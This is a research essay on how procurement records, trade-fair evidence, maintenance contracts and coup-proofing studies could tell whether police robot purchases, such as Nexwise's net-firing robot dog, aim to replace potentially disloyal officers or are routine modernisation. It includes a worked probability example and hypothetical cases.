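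The Omega Research Foundation now publishes some of its trade fair data in a searchable form. According to its *New arms fair and exhibitor data added to Omega's website* (2026), users can follow a company from one event to the next and see how the marketing of a type of equipment changes. Some records are incomplete, and exhibitor lists are not available for every fair. An earlier version, described in Campaign Against Arms Trade's *Arms Fairs Uncovered* (2022), covered hundreds of fairs and tens of thousands of attendees.

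Visiting a fair can reveal things that a list does not. At Milipol, a security fair in Paris, researchers from Amnesty and the Omega Research Foundation found Chinese companies marketing torture equipment. The EU has banned trade in such equipment since 2006 and its display at fairs since 2019. Omega's *Milipol trade fair bans the presence of torture instruments on Chinese stands* (2025) reports that the organizers took measures against the companies.

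Omega Research Foundation's *Omega monitoring at Eurosatory highlights prohibited equipment and emerging risks* reports that several companies selling small armed drones at the military fair said police forces already had their systems or that they could adapt them for police use. SIPRI would count a drone this small only if it was built to destroy itself in an attack and went to a force that SIPRI covers. The companies' remarks don't prove a sale, but researchers can use them to decide which product names to look for in police notices.

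*Surveillance Technology at the Fair* similarly used exhibitors to find companies that sell tools for intercepting communications. It identified several in Europe and the Middle East that, in its authors' judgment, were marketing these tools to adversaries of the United States and NATO. Evidence that a company marketed a product to a government is weaker than evidence of a sale, and much weaker than evidence that the government used the product.

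China's Ministry of Public Security organizes its own fairs. *China International Exhibition on Police Equipment kicks off in Beijing* (2025), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, says the ministry's 2025 exhibition attracted 835 companies and had a special area for unmanned equipment for the first time. In September 2026, one of the ministry's research institutes hosted a smaller expo in Lianyungang, with more than 100 companies and a section on export services. In *Robotic dog plays officer*, Zhao (2026) describes meeting a police sergeant from Seychelles who was studying an AI system for interrogations. Delegates also came from Zimbabwe, Uzbekistan and Burkina Faso. If these countries later buy Chinese police equipment, their attendance may help explain where they found it, but attendance alone doesn't show that they bought anything.

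### Nexwise's robot dog

One machine at the Lianyungang expo came closer to replacing an officer's judgment than any in the police orders described above. The Chinese company Nexwise showed a robot dog that fires a net at anyone who raises a knife in front of it. Tay reports that the dog is trained to respond on its own to more than 200 scenarios, including suspicious or hostile behaviour. If it fires the net automatically, it can use force on a person without an officer's approval.

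The number of scenarios does not show how often the dog would fire its net. It might do so in only one of the 200 and respond to the others with a spoken warning or an alert to headquarters. A demonstration with an actor also provides little evidence of how the dog behaves in a crowded street, or of whether police can set it to wait for permission.

A robot dog at the 2025 exhibition shows that an "autonomous" machine can still leave confrontations to people. According to Global Times, police can give it a patrol task with one click, and it finds its own way around a spilled fruit crate. If somebody kicks it, it alerts the command centre and tracks the attacker by face, but officers decide whether to issue a warning.

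The sales figures are also vague. Tay reports that "embodied AI devices such as the robodog" have gone to 30 prefecture-level cities in nine provinces, which may include other Nexwise machines. The figure of more than 20 export countries explicitly covers both the dog and other products. The article names Ningxia, Guangxi and the city of Zhuhai as users of the dog, but does not give the number sold, the price or the public bodies that bought it. It quotes Nexwise's head of overseas business but no buyer. Tay was in China on a programme organized by the China Public Diplomacy Association, which is another reason to seek independent confirmation.

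Award notices could provide that confirmation. A researcher could start with Zhuhai, because the article names it, and search for Nexwise's registered Chinese name and the product's name. Resellers win many Chinese contracts, so the search should also include general terms such as "police robot dog" and "net launcher". The researcher would then have to link each matching award to a city and a buyer. A sale to a sports venue or a street-cleaning department would support the claim about 30 cities, but it would not show that police were using the dog.

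The tender document would be the best evidence of autonomy. It might require the robot dog to launch its net automatically, or require an officer to confirm each launch from a control screen. If it required confirmation, the buyer would have rejected automatic launch, the feature that makes the machine important to the dependence argument, regardless of what the dog can do at an expo. A document that did not mention the launcher might mean that the city had bought an unarmed version.

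The sales claim would be easier to confirm than to refute. Awards for the robot dog from 25 cities would strongly support it, but finding awards from only three would prove little, because so many purchases never appear in award notices. A better way to look for evidence against the claim would be to check cities whose police regularly publish orders for other robots. If Nexwise claimed to have sold to those cities but their records showed no purchase of the dog, directly or through a reseller, its claim would look doubtful.

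### Why sellers' claims are both inflated and incomplete

Companies have reasons to exaggerate. An "autonomous" robot sounds more advanced than one that alerts an officer, and "sold to 30 cities" sounds better than "lent to 30 cities for a trial". State media and officials may repeat these claims to promote the industry. Companies can also mislead without lying, by combining several products in one total or counting a signed agreement as a sale.

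Buyers may prevent a company from revealing its real sales. The Pudong police required their supplier to ask permission before using the smart equipment rooms in publicity, and Hikvision would not discuss its camera project in Moyu because the project was secret. A large sales total with no named customers could therefore come from a company that is exaggerating or from one that is keeping its customers' secrets. Researchers should not reduce every sales claim by a standard amount, since the most sensitive sales may never appear in a seller's publicity.

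Stock exchange filings are usually more reliable than claims at a fair, because regulators can punish a listed company for misleading investors. But they mainly cover large contracts. UBTech's 264 million yuan deal in Guangxi was big enough to matter to its shareholders, but a 1.8 million yuan order like Pudong's would rarely matter to shareholders in a large company. Unlisted companies may not have to publish anything. A contract announcement records what the buyer agreed to pay, so researchers need later accounts to check whether the company delivered and was paid.

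Patents can contain technical details that buyers and sellers leave out of their announcements. A patent for a net launcher, for example, might describe who or what gives the command to fire. But companies patent many ideas they never sell, and applications usually become public about 18 months after filing. Patents are most useful alongside other records, as in the Reuters review of Chinese military humanoids.

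### Parts, maintenance and updates

Supplier records can also show what police need to keep a machine running. In *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System*, Haver combined exhibition documents with procurement records to find American products in Chinese police systems. Police in Xinjiang appear to have bought at least 481 hard drives from the American companies Seagate and Western Digital in the first part of 2022. Some of the drives were designed for surveillance. A procurement notice for a Chinese camera system might not mention the foreign disks that store its video.

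In one case, Haver could compare a seller's claim with buyers' records. A Chinese equipment company claimed in a brochure that more than 80 police bodies used video analysis software from Cognitech, a Californian company. Procurement records from 2010 to 2021 show that many Chinese police bodies had bought or used Cognitech's products. The records make the company's claim plausible but do not confirm the figure of 80.

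The records sometimes include expert assessments that Chinese agencies publish to justify buying a foreign product. Haver found that some agencies wanted equipment that worked better than Chinese alternatives, while others probably needed to match what their partner organizations already used. Many sales went through distributors or local subsidiaries.

Export licences would have shown little of this trade. The United States put 21 Chinese police bodies on a list of restricted buyers in 2019 and 2020, but Haver judged that many of the products she examined were very likely outside existing controls. Sellers would not have needed licences for those products, so there would be none to publish.

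Maintenance contracts can show that a system is still in use years after its purchase. In late 2021, police in Kashgar asked for bids to maintain their information systems, and the documents described a facial recognition warning system that was part of Xinjiang's central data platform. The request suggests that the police had the system and still wanted it to work, whereas the original purchase could only have shown that they wanted one.

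Updates are harder to find in buyers' records because a warranty or service contract may already cover them. The supplier's manuals and release notes could show that a patrol robot can now follow people, or fire a net without confirmation. These documents may be more useful than the original award notice for detecting when a machine no longer needs an officer's approval, but suppliers often give them only to customers.

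A list of parts also shows whom a government depends on. A police force that replaces officers with machines may need foreign disks and processors to keep the machines running, and foreign governments can restrict their supply. China has been trying to reduce this risk. In 2025 an officer at one of the Ministry of Public Security's research institutes told Global Times that much police equipment already used Chinese chips and was moving towards using only domestic ones. The ministry was also promoting a police version of Huawei's HarmonyOS to connect vehicles, body cameras and phones. Haver's evidence ends in 2022, so the police may since have replaced some of the foreign parts she found, which would make them less dependent on American companies and more dependent on Huawei.

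## Which purchase patterns would separate replacement from modernization

Two police forces can buy the same patrol robot for different reasons. One may serve a ruler who wants to depend on fewer people (loyalty-replacing automation, or "replacement"), while the other only wants better or cheaper patrols (routine modernization). To tell these motives apart, a researcher needs evidence that would be likely under one but not the other.

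If the police are modernizing, they would likely buy machines first for work that is dull, dangerous or short of staff, such as traffic, rescue and bomb disposal. They would compare prices, and an officer who could stop the use of force before the purchase would still be able to afterwards. If the ruler is replacing people who might refuse orders, the machines would likely go where a refusal would hurt the ruler most, even if plenty of people would do that work for modest pay. Fewer people would be able to stop the machines, and the ruler would be willing to pay extra for that. Both explanations predict more cameras, drones and tenders that mention AI, so an increase in any of these doesn't distinguish between them.

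One order can also serve both purposes. A finance ministry might approve robots to save wages while the ruler's security adviser wants them because they can't join a mutiny. Records can reveal the adviser's reason only if it changed what the police bought, which unit received the equipment or how many officers the police kept.

### Which units a fearful ruler would automate first

Research on coup-proofing, the ways rulers protect themselves from their own armed forces, gives some idea of where replacement would start. In the Weatherhead East Asian Institute's *WEAI Author Q&A*, Greitens discusses her book on secret police and describes a "coercive dilemma". A dictator who fears a coup tends to create several rival forces and recruit them from a narrow group, while one who fears a popular uprising is better served by a single chain of command and officers from all parts of society. Greitens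 based this on a comparison of Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines, using archives and more than 140 interviews.

A ruler who fears a coup would probably make different purchases from one who fears an uprising. The first might give machines to a small guard outside the army's command and keep their controls separate from everyone else's. The second would have more use for one national system that finds organizers early. Greitens says that forces of this kind, such as East Germany's Stasi, substitute intelligence for violence. A purchase order that puts all control in one office fits the fear of an uprising better than the fear of a coup, because a plotter who captured that office would command everything.

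Machines might also let a ruler escape the dilemma, as foreign soldiers seem to have done for some dictators. *The dictator's legionnaires* (Mehrl and Escribà-Folch, 2023) argues that foreign recruits have few ties to the local population and owe their jobs to the ruler. Using data for 1946 to 2010, it finds that dictators with more personal power were more likely to recruit foreigners, and that foreign recruits reduced the risk of both coups and mass uprisings. A robot has no local ties either, but the ruler still has to trust whoever controls its software.

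*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) finds that "counterbalancing", in which rulers set other security forces against the army, makes coups less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist the plotters. But counterbalancing does not reduce the number of attempts, and creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021) adds that rival forces can breed resentment in the army and make a coup attempt more likely to grow into a civil war. A ruler who wanted a robotic guard would therefore have reason to hide it from his own generals as well as from foreign researchers.

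A ruler may also need trusted units in two places at once. Powell (2017) argues that leaders hesitate to deploy their coup-proofing units against rebels when the risk of a coup is high. Among authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011, he found that heavy coup-proofing was associated with a considerably higher likelihood of civil war when coup risk was high, and with no change when it was low. Machines could patrol a distant province while those units stayed in the capital.

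These studies suggest that a ruler would give machines to the people he trusts most and cut the people he trusts least. A presidential guard might buy the robots while the riot police lose posts. A researcher who looked for both changes only within the same unit would miss the connection between them. None of the studies tested this for machines, so it is only an inference from how rulers have managed people.

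Rulers also have alternatives. Risa Brooks, reviewing Greitens's book in Feaver, Brooks and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26* (2019), points out that Hosni Mubarak prevented a coup in Egypt for three decades through a "grand bargain" with the army. Some communist governments in Eastern Europe relied on close monitoring by the party. Another reviewer, Joseph Wright, objects that security forces anticipate and react to a ruler's attempts to constrain them. Police officers often help specify their own equipment, and a riot unit that suspected robots would replace it could insist on an operator for every machine.

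### Seven patterns and what could explain them

The table sets out seven patterns that might distinguish replacement from modernization.

| Pattern | Record that would show it | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people in use-of-force units | Staff tables and job adverts, by unit | Too few recruits, budget cuts, outsourcing | Whether the state abolished posts it could have filled |
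| Regime-protection units buy before traffic or rescue units | Buyer and end user in notices and contracts | Elite units have more money and more dangerous work | Whether ordinary units later get the same machines |
| No local approval, or control in one office | Tender documents, user permissions, manuals | Coordination and auditing | Whether a local commander can still stop the machine |
| Machines able to apply force | Specifications; orders for nets or gas | Sieges, bombs, officers' safety | Who confirms each use, and against whom |
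| Orders after refusals or purges | Dates of budgets and notices; trials and dismissals | Unrest, national campaigns, the budget calendar | Orders in places with unrest but no refusals |
| More machines than the task needs | Quantities, sites and shifts in the tender document | Bulk discounts, support for industry, corruption | Delivery addresses, chargers, training places |
| Dearer autonomy where remote control would do | Competing bids and score sheets | Savings on operators, poor radio links | How long the savings take to cover the extra price |

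A fall in the number of riot police would be the most direct sign of replacement, but it would probably come late, because a cautious ruler would keep the officers until the machines worked. The number of authorized posts is more useful than the number of officers. Suppose a riot unit with 1,000 posts, all filled, buys robots and has 800 officers three years later. If it still has 1,000 posts and keeps advertising the other 200, it is short of recruits. If it abolished 200 posts while qualified people were applying, somebody chose to have fewer officers. The reason may only have been to save money, so the next step is to check whether clerks and traffic police lost posts at the same rate. Beraja and colleagues found a fall in police hiring in China, but we can't tell from their data whether posts were abolished, because the data cover new recruits and not authorized posts.

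To judge whether regime-protection units buy first, researchers need to know which units those are. *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin, 2021) offers a starting point with its dataset of state security forces from 1960 to 2010. For her book, De Bruin compiled details of each force's supervision, staffing, equipment and deployment in 110 countries. Researchers would have to add forces created since 2010, then match the forces to the buyers named in procurement notices.

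The task a robot performs matters as much as the unit that buys it. A bomb disposal robot for a presidential guard is easy to explain as modernization, as was the purchase of two robots by New York's special operations bureau. A patrol robot for the same guard is harder to explain that way, because presidential guards are rarely short of personnel. Such orders are also among those governments are most likely to hide. Russia's National Guard, for example, moved even its ordinary purchases to closed tenders.

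Control from headquarters is common in modern police equipment and often sensible, for example to keep drones from colliding. It matters more whether a local commander who objects can stop the machine. A tender document might require an on-site stop button or let the local station cancel a task, or it might reserve both powers for headquarters. It should also state what the machine does when it loses its connection. Local police stay in control if a disconnected patrol robot stops and waits for an officer, but not if it continues its last order.

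Even a written requirement for human approval can mean little in practice. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) discusses Lavender, an Israeli military system that recommended people in Gaza as targets. The Israeli army said that analysts checked whether each target met the criteria of international law, but investigative reports found that they spent only 20 seconds on a target, to confirm that it was a man. A researcher should therefore look for how many actions each operator has to approve. An operator who has to approve 100 actions an hour has 36 seconds for each and can hardly refuse any of them on the merits.

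Purchase records may also leave open the hardest question, which is whether a robot would carry out an illegal order. Forethought describes hypothetical military robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. A tender document for such robots could mention legal compliance repeatedly and still allow them to carry out an illegal order.

Only a machine that can hurt, restrain or block people can take over the act that an officer might refuse. If reasonably complete records show no purchases of such machines, that is good evidence against full replacement, but weaker evidence against partial replacement, in which cameras and drones let a smaller number of loyal officers do the work. Orders for consumables can help show how a force expects to use its equipment. A police force that keeps one net launcher for armed attackers needs a few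 dozen nets a year, including training. An order for 5,000 nets suggests that it expects to use them on crowds, although people might still fire every one.

Timing is probably the easiest pattern to misread. Officers are most likely to refuse orders during unrest, and unrest leads Chinese police to buy more surveillance equipment whether or not anyone refuses. A fair test would compare places where officers refused with places that had similar protests but obedient police. The researcher also needs the date of the first budget line, because a purchase planned before the refusal can't be a response to it. Refusals can also stay secret for a long time. The transcripts of Xu Qinxian's trial came out 36 years after he refused to lead his troops into Beijing.

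Research on past rulers gives mixed support to this pattern. Kyzym (2024), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, found that dictators moderately increase counterbalancing after a failed coup. But Mehrl, Pfander and colleagues (2025), in *Guardians of the Regime*, found no evidence that coup attempts at home make dictators more likely to create a secret police, although successful coups in neighbouring countries did appear to do so. If rulers buy machines in the same way, an order might follow a mutiny in a neighbouring country, and a researcher who looked only at domestic events would miss the trigger.

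An excessive quantity is easier to measure. Suppose a city wants two robots on patrol from each of its 12 police stations, with a third robot charging at each. That makes 36, or 40 with spares. If the city orders 200, 160 of them have no stated job. The extra robots could be a subsidy to a local manufacturer. This is a real possibility in China, where UBTech's large Guangxi order turned out to be mainly for robot development. The rest of the order might show what the police intend. If it includes 200 chargers and training for 200 operators, the police plan to run the whole fleet under human control. If it includes as many chargers but training for only ten operators, they expect the robots to work mostly by themselves, or expect someone else to run them.

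Comparing the extra price of autonomy with the wages it saves may be the best way to test whether cost explains an order. Suppose a remote-controlled robot costs 300,000 yuan, an autonomous one costs 500,000, and an operator costs 100,000 yuan a year. If the autonomous model saves one operator per robot, it recovers the extra 200,000 yuan in two years. But if one operator can already control ten robots, autonomy saves only 10,000 yuan per robot each year, and recovering the extra price takes 20 years, longer than most robots would last. The police might still have a practical reason to buy the autonomous model, such as tunnels without a radio signal. Without such a reason, they would be spending more to remove a few operators than they would save in wages.

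This test will become less useful as prices fall, because every police force will have a financial reason to choose autonomy if it becomes cheaper than remote control. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 after manufacturers expand production.

The strongest evidence of replacement would be a riot unit losing posts it could have filled while a unit closer to the ruler gets machines that local commanders can't stop. Unusual timing or a large order is much weaker evidence, because ordinary politics and bad budgeting routinely produce both.

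### Whether machines only shift the dependence

A ruler who replaces police with robots still needs operators, technicians and suppliers, but depending on 50 people is different from depending on 1,000. If 100 of 1,000 riot police refuse an order, the ruler still has 900. If he has replaced them with robots, 50 operators and five engineers, a single engineer could stop everything by locking the control system. But he can vet, watch and reward 55 people far more easily than 1,000, so a refusal may become less likely but more damaging.

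Rulers would probably treat engineers much as they have treated soldiers. They could hire foreigners, divide the passwords among people who distrust one another, or give a second team its own machines. Some of these precautions would show up in purchases. A ruler worried about his supplier would want the source code, a stock of spare parts, and his own staff to do the repairs. He might also buy from several companies so that no single one could disable the whole fleet.

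These orders are ambiguous too. A police force with no political worries might want the source code to protect itself from hackers. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and that no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Buying from several companies can therefore protect a democracy from its leader or a dictator from his suppliers, depending on who can command all the machines at once.

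Companies might gain even more power than engineers. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as democracies to losing control as AI becomes part of their basic functions. He cites a Palantir executive who said in 2021 that the American software company wanted to become "the US government's central operating system". Veitch's argument is mainly about AI escaping legal control, so it supports the general worry better than any specific claim about police robots. A dictator also has ways to control a domestic supplier outside contracts, such as arresting its owner.

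The reply therefore gives good reason to expect replacement to be slow and partial. It doesn't show that replacement would fail, because a ruler only has to consider the new people more reliable than the old ones.

### Why regime type is a poor filter

It would be convenient to search for these patterns only in dictatorships, but the June 2026 study by Sania and colleagues gives reasons not to. They compared six AI systems in six countries:

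- Flock Safety's licence plate cameras in the United States
- police vans with live facial recognition in the United Kingdom
- SlimmeCheck, a program for detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam
- Lavender in Israel
- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang's central police data system
- Sfera, which lets passengers on the Moscow metro pay by face

For each system they examined ten stages, from the original idea through procurement and testing to current use. They found many of the same features enabling authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected the features to differ greatly. Several systems combined large amounts of data or gave the police data that other offices had collected for administration. Rules were often weak, and users ignored the safeguards that did exist. The Flock cameras were the least centralized of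 the six, with neighbourhoods, businesses and police all involved, and this made it harder to hold anyone responsible for misuse.

A checklist that counts centralized data and weak oversight as signs of replacement would produce false positives, flagging police systems in London and the United States as well as Xinjiang's. As Sania and colleagues describe them, none of the six systems removed the people who make arrests or fire weapons. Features that make abuse easier should therefore count for little as evidence of replacement, even if they matter for other reasons.

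The study doesn't show that regime type is irrelevant to motive. Escribà-Folch, Böhmelt and Pilster (2020) argue that personalist dictators, who rule with weak institutions and narrow support, are more strongly associated with counterbalancing than other autocrats. That is a reason to be more suspicious of such a ruler before looking at any purchase. But the suspicion has to come from evidence about the ruler, and features in a tender that democracies also buy should not add to it.

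Sania and colleagues also warn against generalizing from six cases. They relied on information available in English and chose only systems that fitted a definition of surveillance, predictive policing or information control. They left the study of features that limit abuse to later research. Because they did not sample ordinary government systems, they could not show how often the same features occur where nothing goes wrong, and estimating false positives requires that rate.

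### Turning signs into a probability

An example with invented numbers shows how much evidence a few signs can provide. Suppose that of 2,000 orders for police robots, 100 are for replacement and 1,900 are for modernization. Headquarters controls the robots in 60 percent of the replacement orders and 20 percent of the others, so this sign is three times as common in replacement orders. Local commanders cannot stop the robots in 30 percent of the replacement orders and 5 percent of the others, so that sign is six times as common.

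| Orders | Replacement | Modernization | Chance of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Headquarters control | 60 | 380 | 14% |
| Headquarters control and no local stop, if the signs are independent | 18 | 19 | 49% |
| The same, if a common software package combines the two | 18 | 76 | 19% |

The same calculation works with odds. A 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19. A sign that multiplies the odds by three raises them to 3 to 19, or 14 percent, and a second sign that multiplies them by six raises them to 18 to 19, or 49 percent. Two fairly strong signs therefore turn a remote possibility into roughly an even chance. If 37 buyers' orders showed both signs, a researcher who accused all of them would be wrong about 19.

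The 49 percent figure assumes that the signs are independent within each group, so that an order with one sign is no more likely to have the other. This is often untrue of police equipment. Suppose a popular software package gives headquarters control and happens to lack a local stop button. Modernizing forces that buy it will show both signs. In the last row of the table, 20 percent of the modernization orders with headquarters control also lack a local stop button, instead of 5 percent. Each sign is as common overall as before, but together they raise the chance of replacement to only 19 percent. If every order with headquarters control lacked a local stop button, the missing button would add no information and the chance would stay at 14 percent.

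Several of the seven patterns probably overlap. An autonomous robot costs more, needs fewer operators and is easier to run from headquarters, so a single decision to buy one could produce three signs. A researcher should count them separately only if the buyer could easily have chosen differently on each.

The starting figure matters just as much. If only 1 percent of orders were for replacement, the same two independent signs would raise the chance to 15 percent. Missing signs should count too. Of the 2,000 orders, 1,560 do not give headquarters control, and only 40 of those, or 2.6 percent, are for replacement. A researcher who looks for seven patterns and reports only the two that turned up will exaggerate the danger. But a missing sign counts as evidence only if the documents are complete.

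### Whether anyone has tested these patterns

These ratios would have to be estimated from orders whose purpose is known. The main studies of Chinese procurement, by ChinaFile and by Beraja and colleagues, don't provide such estimates because neither tested purchase patterns against confirmed cases of replacement.

Mehrl and colleagues' study of secret police is a closer model because they tested many possible signs at once, although the study concerned institutions and not purchases. They started with 44 measures that might predict when a ruler creates a secret police, such as protests, coup attempts, oil income and the ruler's personal power, using data on 120 autocratic countries from 1951 to 2018. They then discarded the measures that added little, using LASSO, which Beraja and colleagues applied to the weather, and a simpler alternative.

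Nine measures helped predict the creation of a secret police in all four versions of the test. Rulers were more likely to create one if they had concentrated power in their own hands, spent more on the military, or faced protests and organizations opposed to the system. The existing degree of counterbalancing did not help predict it. Mehrl and colleagues conclude that rulers create a secret police to prevent threats from growing, and need enough money and power to do so.

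The results are uncertain because they rest on only 31 cases of a ruler creating a secret police, and some estimates are imprecise. The estimate for protest, for example, is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero. When Mehrl and colleagues applied the same measures to paramilitary forces that counterbalance the army, several effects changed direction, including those of protest and military spending. Patterns that predict one kind of loyal force may therefore not predict another, and they may not predict the use of robots either.

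In the same study, rulers created a secret police in only about one in every hundred country-years. This suggests that 5 percent may be too high a starting figure for an ordinary purchase, though it isn't a direct estimate for robot orders. A similar study of replacement would first need a few dozen confirmed cases, and the evidence so far contains no clear case.

### An ageing country buys patrol robots

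In an imaginary country, the number of young adults is falling. The police lose 600 officers a year to retirement and can recruit only 400. After five years the force has shrunk from 10,000 officers to 9,000, and some of those lost were in riot units. The police then buy 300 robots that patrol at night without an operator.

In a country with a shortage of recruits, several of the patterns may be present, but the shortage explains all of them. Falling headcount is not evidence of replacement there because almost every police force is shrinking. If 60 percent of modernizing forces lose officers, and so do 60 percent of forces whose ruler wants to replace them, then a 5 percent chance that the ruler wants replacement is still 5 percent after headcount falls.

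Other records could confirm the shortage. If it is real, the police would keep advertising vacant posts and might raise pay or the age limit for recruits. Hospitals and care homes would also be buying robots. The police would send the machines first to quiet districts and night shifts, where they save the most labour, and riot units would be among the last to get them.

However, a shortage of recruits can have political causes. Mehrl and Escribà-Folch discuss earlier research finding that some governments hire foreign soldiers because they distrust much of their own population. Bahrain, for example, excluded Shia citizens from its armed forces and recruited foreigners, largely in response to a coup attempt in 1981 and an uprising in the mid-1990s. Such a government could truthfully report a shortage of suitable recruits. The best evidence would be how the police treat applicants. If they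 take nearly everyone who qualifies and still have vacancies, the robot purchases are probably modernization. If they turn away qualified people from one ethnic or religious group and then buy robots to fill the gap, concern about loyalty is the better explanation.

If the police pass this test, the purchase counts as modernization, even though it leaves the country with 1,000 fewer officers who could refuse an order. A later ruler could exploit that reduction without buying anything. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of unplanned result.

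### A rescue fleet gets a software update

In a harder case, a hypothetical emergency ministry buys 500 four-legged robots to search collapsed buildings. The robots can carry 30 kilograms, follow a person and clear debris. The ministry justifies the quantity by the number of fire stations, and the local fire chief must approve every use. Checking this order against the seven patterns would reveal nothing suspicious.

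Two years later, the supplier sends a software update under the existing maintenance contract. The robots can now form a line, advance on a crowd and push people back, and the interior ministry can command them without the fire chief's approval. The state publishes no tender because it has bought nothing new. It now has 500 robots that can use force, but its procurement records still list them as a rescue fleet.

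The researcher was right to classify the original order as modernization. The ministry may have had no other purpose at the time.

The Sfera system in Moscow's metro is a partial parallel. The authorities presented it as a modern way to pay fares. According to reports cited by Sania and colleagues, by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests. Police arrested some past protesters ahead of major holidays, before any protest had begun. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempted law enforcement from its restrictions, so a change in the law could matter as much as a change in the software. An important difference from the imaginary fleet is that police officers still had to make the arrests.

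Evidence of the update might appear outside the original tender. The interior ministry might order gas cartridges that fit the robots, or pay for crowd control training at a site where the fire service keeps the robots. An agreement to transfer the robots between ministries would be stronger evidence. The original specification might also include spare mounting points and power connections that a rescue robot doesn't need, since software can't add a gas launcher to a robot that has nowhere to mount one. In this case, though, the robots push people with their own bodies, so they need no launchers or cartridges, and the supplier could provide the training under the same maintenance contract.

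The maintenance contract may be the most useful document. It could require the supplier to publish every change that affects the use of force and to get the fire service's approval before installing it. A contract that lets the supplier or another ministry change the robots remotely, without telling the fire service, would be a warning two years before the update. This warning would be weak, because many ordinary software contracts allow remote updates so that suppliers can fix faults quickly.
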